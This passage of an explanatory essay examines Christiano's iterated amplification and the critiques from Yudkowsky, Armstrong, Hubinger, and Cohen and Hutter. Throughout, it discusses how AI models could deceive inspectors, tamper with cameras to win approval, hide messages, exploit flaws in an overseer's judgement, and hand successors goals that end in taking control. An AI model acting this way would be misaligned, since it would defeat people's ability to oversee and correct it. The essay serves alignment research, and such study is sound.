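Christiano's argument starts from a policy that never responds, so the loop has to build up every ability from what people do in short sittings. If the loop started from a current language model instead, many of the early rounds would be unnecessary. The model can already do calculus and was trained on many textbooks on general relativity, so the one-day workers could ask it about either subject.

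Giving the person a fixed copy of the original language model could also raise the limit on what the process can achieve. Christiano's description of the fixed point counts all the person's tools, apart from the learner itself, as part of the person. If the fixed copy is one of those tools, the fixed point is what people with that model could achieve, which is far more than people could achieve with pen and paper. The remaining difficulty is with concepts that neither the person nor the model has, and that take longer to develop than one sitting allows.

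When meeting halfway comes first, *Mimicry and meeting halfway* relies on bootstrapping to carry the learner from the intersection of human and machine abilities up to the machine's own abilities. These might be below a person's in one respect and far above in another, so "human level" is not a single point on this path. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* leaves open whether bootstrapping can get that far. To settle the question, researchers would need a method of amplification and an obstruction that exactly marks its limit. They can find both for invented cases such as the random function, but nobody seems to have done so for real people and open-ended work.

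In 2016 Christiano thought capability amplification looked less tractable than his other research problems and was probably a poor choice for machine learning researchers. By 2018 he had run the experiments on five puzzles, and he told Yudkowsky that he felt he was making continuous, significant progress. Neither remark is an estimate of how capable the loop would make the AI.

With a strong starting model, the second condition, that each round gains more than it loses, becomes the doubtful one, because the person has to add something to what the model would do alone. People did so in the 2022 sandwiching experiment, but reviewers working with CriticGPT mainly removed its false alarms. If the human contribution shrinks to nothing, the loop continues with the model learning only from its own longer reasoning, and it converges to whatever that reasoning converges to, whether or not it is correct.

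## How exact the imitation has to be

A loop that makes the learner very capable is of little use if it loses the person's good intentions. In 2018, along with his challenge about inventing Hessian-free optimisation, Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of Christiano's approach on this point, and Christiano replied passage by passage. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a straw version of the proposal. His general complaint was that Christiano could answer each objection separately, but that he himself could not find one version of the scheme that survived all of them at once.

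### What an exact copy would carry over

Yudkowsky was excited by the proposal's idea that an exact imitation of a person has exactly that person's good intentions. He considered some people, including Christiano, good enough to trust with enormous power.

Exact imitation would also avoid what he called the X-and-only-X problem, which is that checking that a program does X is much easier than checking that its author aimed at X and nothing else. Suppose developers train a system to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily reward success by running each program and counting its moves. But a program might solve the cube and also use the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals, which no test on cubes would reveal. An exact copy of an honest programmer would add no hidden function, because the programmer would not add one.

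Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve this problem, but he thought it implausible and was not relying on it. He also saw the danger slightly differently, arguing that training on cubes rewards only X but may produce a system that has its own aim Y and acts in ways that serve both.

### When copying takes more ability than the task

Yudkowsky argued that it is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one that plays so much like him that a scholar can't tell the difference. The same difficulty led Christiano to meeting halfway, but here it affects safety. A system that could exactly imitate a person's day of thought would have to be cleverer than the person, and Yudkowsky expected it to be a superintelligence. Developers would need this extremely powerful system before they could begin, with no assurance that it was sincerely trying to imitate anyone. They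 could probably also build other dangerous systems well before this one.

In earlier conversations, Christiano had mentioned a possible way to use such untrustworthy systems. Developers would train perhaps a million different predictors, hoping that at least one was faithful. Where the predictors disagreed, the developers would ask a real person and discard the predictors that did badly.

Yudkowsky estimated how many human answers it would take to rule out a dishonest predictor. If such a predictor moves only a millionth of its probability from real human answers to harmful ones, each real answer multiplies its odds relative to an honest predictor by about 0.999999. After a million answers, the odds are still about 37% of their starting value, and reducing them a thousandfold takes about 6.9 million answers. If each answer takes a person one day and a working year has 250 days, that is more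 than 27,000 years of work. Yudkowsky doubled the number of answers to guard against dishonest predictors that survive by luck.

Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of answers for each bad predictor. But running a million predictors would also be extremely slow. Yudkowsky could imagine accepting a twentyfold slowdown, but Christiano thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly doom the approach, and he had already become pessimistic about large collections of predictors.

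### Which inexact copies are good enough

If a copy can be inexact, its safety depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky compared three cases:

- A copy that is exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less clever would probably be safe.
- A copy whose output is close to his on some numerical measure probably would not, because a clever adversary could hide a great deal in small differences.
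- A copy that people can't tell from a human could still have any harmful property that people can't detect.

Developers can't choose the first kind, because training determines where the errors fall. Repetition makes the problem harder, since each round copies a team that already includes inexact copies. If each round has an independent 1% chance of losing the person's good intentions, the chance of keeping them through 50 rounds is about 61%.

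Christiano replied that his argument doesn't depend on close imitation. The learner can make mistakes "all over the place" as long as it doesn't direct its intelligence towards harmful ends. For example, a translator with poor French and a translator who wants to start a quarrel may make the same number of errors, but the second will choose the errors that do the most damage. Christiano wanted a learner that made only the first translator's kind of error. It would not be hostile, but it might be less competent, and amplification would have to make up for that.

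This requirement is weaker than exact imitation and seems more achievable. It is also harder to measure, because counting the learner's errors doesn't show whether anything inside the learner selected them.

### Well-meaning parts and the whole

Yudkowsky also doubted that a committee would inherit its members' intentions. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person in a room who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese, but the person doesn't understand it and so, Yudkowsky pointed out, can't use the room to order a favourite dish. Similarly, if a million kind people each carry out one step of a program, their kindness doesn't affect what the program does. Permission to break the rules wouldn't help, because none of them knows what any step is for.

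He called the tree of one-day workers a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". If only the tree as a whole understands a plan, nobody in it can judge whether the plan is good.

In Christiano's view, systems acquire harmful aims through specific pressures, such as a search for whatever earns the highest score. He proposed to start with weak agents that do no harmful search internally, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such a search, and repeat. He denied that he was assuming the whole would be good just because its parts were.

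Yudkowsky could see one way for a committee of limited people to become much cleverer than its members, which was to search for whatever they approved of most, but he expected the result to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that such a search would bring back the problem he was trying to solve, and said the underlying disagreement was about whether people can divide difficult thinking into parts.

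The experiments on splitting tasks matter for safety as well as competence, because people who can't divide a problem are likely to fall back on the kind of search Christiano needs to control. A reader of Christiano's work pointed out another danger for a committee that can follow any program. An attacker might spread a hostile program over many messages that each look harmless, much as some computer attacks reuse fragments of legitimate code.

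Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce a safe and powerful AI system unless its developers already had a safe superintelligence. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real but thought rival approaches faced them too. His answer needed two further methods, and he said he would largely agree that his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

### Knowing why the learner acted

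Informed oversight, one of the two, would let an overseer judge an action using everything the learner knew when it chose that action. The copied picture from the beginning shows why it isn't enough for the overseer to be smarter than the learner. If the learner looked up the original in an external memory, the overseer can check what it looked at, but if the learner memorised the original during training, the only record is in its weights.

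Christiano suggested training a second model that shares weights with the learner and explains what the learner is doing. The overseer would need to know the facts the learner relied on, but wouldn't have to reconstruct every step of its reasoning.

Some work is much easier to justify than other work. In examples discussed in Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a learner that solves a Sudoku can show why its answer is right, and developers can easily reward it for that. A picture that may contain a secret message is harder to justify, because extracting a message proves that there is one, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. A long business plan is probably more like the picture.

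*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a closely related problem, in which a model predicts what cameras will show and a planning algorithm searches for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model has information about the tampering, but people who see only the predicted pictures do not. Christiano, Cotra and Xu still called the problem open, three years after the exchange with Yudkowsky.

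Even an overseer who could read the learner's thoughts might find nothing suspicious. One reader suggested that the learner might be thinking about something unrelated that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. Training would reinforce that line of thought because it earned a high rating, even though the learner never planned an attack. One proposed remedy is for the overseer to inspect every earlier version, find where the flaw began to develop, and retrain from just before that point. The overseer would still have to recognise the flaw or at least admit to being unsure.

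MONA, Google DeepMind's short-sighted training method, removes only part of the pressure towards harmful behaviour. One of its developers explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that an agent can still have a reason to win approval by bad means within a single step. So the overseer must still understand each step.

### Training for the worst case

The other method has to prevent failures that are too rare to affect average performance. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with similarly dividing the whole alignment problem into the difficulty of overseeing a system and the need to avoid catastrophes.

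Christiano wanted a model that never gives an answer its overseer would judge catastrophic. He thought this much more likely to work if amplification made the overseer significantly smarter than the learner. He was also mainly concerned with failures in which a model actively uses its intelligence to do harm, and not with ordinary blunders. He listed three techniques:

- *Adversarial training* uses another system or a person to look for inputs that make the model fail, and then trains the model on them.
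- *Verification* tries to prove that no input can make the model fail.
- *Transparency* tries to show what happens inside the model, so that developers can predict when it would fail.

Testing alone will miss some failures. If it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure, testing for a thousand times as long finds only about ten more. Verification would cover every input, but it needs an exact definition of failure, which nobody can write for open-ended work. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition. Developers who had such a model for the first round could use amplification to build one for the next. A commenter objected that verification might require running this model far more often than training does, which would take a great deal of computation.

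To explain the case for transparency, Christiano imagined aliens who breed people to solve mathematics problems. The people always cooperate, so tests show nothing wrong. If the aliens could look inside their heads, they might find that the people cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise. He argued that training makes a part of a model intelligent only if the model uses that part during training, so a part that could later do clever harm must already be doing something on the training examples, where inspectors could look for it. This seems a reasonable hope, but it assumes the inspectors would recognise what they found.

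In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler's team trained a filter to reject machine-written text completions that introduced injuries, and gave people a tool to help them find cases the filter had missed. People can usually tell whether a text describes an injury, so the team could study reliability without also solving the problem of oversight.

### Inspecting the model while it trains

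Hubinger's 2020 proposals combine these methods with imitative amplification. In the version described earlier, a person working with the previous model inspects the new one whenever the target changes. But the new model may become deceptive between inspections and then try to hide the deception.

The alternative, relaxed adversarial training, uses the inspectors' judgement throughout. As Hubinger describes it, the model trains jointly on imitation and on reducing the probability of catastrophe that the person and the current model assign to it. The quantity to minimise could be written as

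imitation loss + λ · P(catastrophe)

where λ sets how much weight the inspection gets. The two terms do different jobs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an earlier post by Hubinger, adopts Christiano's idea that people can be happy with a model that does well on average and *always* behaves acceptably. Imitation is responsible for the average and inspection for the "always".

Inspectors may find it hard to recognise deception directly, so Hubinger suggests they check for myopia, a simpler property that rules it out. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and not by the answer's effects. It therefore has no reason to give a person simpler and less useful advice to make that person easier to predict, as a non-myopic model might.

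Training on the inspectors' judgement rewards any change that makes them less worried, whether the model has become safer or merely harder to understand. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a main system is more likely to exploit a helper that directly supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with its goal. Occasional inspections avoid some of that pressure, but they may come too late, and a model not trained to pass them might never pass. Hubinger leaves open which version would work better.

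The early rounds are also awkward because the model and the assistants inspecting it are both weak, so the person has to rely on tools that can make a simple model understandable.

### Whether "aligned" keeps its meaning

Stuart Armstrong raised the objection mentioned earlier to Christiano's ALBA proposal, that a reward may stop tracking human happiness once a successor is powerful enough. In *ALBA*, he called the proposal good in practice but doubted that it makes sense to call an agent aligned without saying how capable it is.

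In his example, each agent chooses the reward for a more powerful successor, until one is powerful enough to take control. The earlier agents don't object, because they share its goal. That goal might be a high score based on what people say about their lives, which may work well until a system can change what they say. The goal never changed, so it is hard to say at which step the agents stopped being aligned.

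Christiano replied that by "aligned" he meant trying its best to do what we want. If an agent gives its successor a goal that clearly conflicts with leaving people in control, it isn't trying its best to do what we want. The agent might not know how to express "leave people in control" as a reward, but Christiano regarded that as a separate problem. The agent also wouldn't need a complete account of human values, since someone can sincerely try to help an alien while knowing very little about what it wants.

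The definition can apply to both weak and strong agents, so it seems to answer Armstrong's conceptual point, but that doesn't mean anyone could check whether an agent meets it. A commenter objected that people might notice a conflict with their interests only after the damage was done, and that a system might change what they value in the meantime. Another defended the proposal, arguing that an agent that seeks only its next rating should be incompetent rather than cunning wherever the ratings are poor.

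People may also find it hard to take back control after something goes wrong. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano said that if AI systems become by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who stop delegating to them may have no comparable alternative.

### The case for imitators

Cohen and Hutter published a more reassuring argument in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would let humanity die out. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, whereas advanced imitation learners should imitate humans well. Since training pushes the learner towards a safe target, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain in detail how training goes wrong.

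Cohen and Hutter examine six such explanations, from Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and others. Christiano considers his only possibly correct.

| Argument | Why an imitator might be dangerous | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | A part that decides what to think about seizes resources to improve its predictions | It has only ever affected a computation, so it has no reason to adopt a more complicated view in which it affects the world |
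| Cartesian demon | The learner suspects that intelligent beings elsewhere supply its data and will insert a harmful "mistake" | It is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from a world like ours |
| Simplicity of optimality | "Do X perfectly" is simpler than "do X as a person would" | No human has ever done anything perfectly in the sense of taking over the world to make sure of it |
| Character destiny | The learner continues a story in which an AI takes over | Human authors can describe a takeover but can't supply a plan that works |
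| Rational subroutine | Imitating human plans requires a planner, which then pursues its own ends | Nothing in the learner carries out the planner's output in the real world |
| Deceptive alignment | The learner imitates people during training and acts on other aims later | The part with those aims adds no accuracy, so training would wear it away |

If the last reply is right, ordinary imitation training removes much of what the inspectors in Hubinger's proposals would look for. Cohen and Hutter admit that the reply isn't decisive, because it depends on the design of the network. A hidden aim may be harder to remove if it uses the same weights as the imitation, though they expect training to gradually remove it even then.

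Their argument applies best to a copy of an unaided person, which is only the starting point of Christiano's loop. They don't discuss people with AI assistants or repeated rounds of training. Their central premise is much weaker there, because we have no record of how a person behaves with thousands of highly capable assistants. If the person is decent and the assistants are safe, the team may well be safe too, but Yudkowsky disputed this inference from safe parts to a safe whole.

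Some of the replies also depend on human limitations. A person can't write a story containing a workable plan for taking over the world, but an assisted team might be able to after many rounds. Cohen and Hutter argue that a part inside an imitator never observes the network affecting the outside world, but in the loop, the training data show what people did after receiving advice from earlier versions of the learner. Learning how advice changes people therefore helps the learner predict them, and the remaining danger is that it uses what it has learned to choose its advice. Myopia, in Hubinger's sense, would rule that out. The reply about deceptive alignment applies better to the loop, since it concerns how training changes weights and not who produced the data.

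Even where the argument holds, it guarantees less than Christiano wants, because a copy could pose no risk of extinction and still be dishonest, careless or loyal to the wrong person. The argument also doesn't cover the approval-based versions of the loop, which train the learner to earn high ratings rather than to resemble anyone. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents trained to be as competent as possible at long-term planning, which they consider a serious existential risk. An approval-directed agent that optimizes only for its next rating is neither, so its safety depends much more on whether the overseer can understand what it did.
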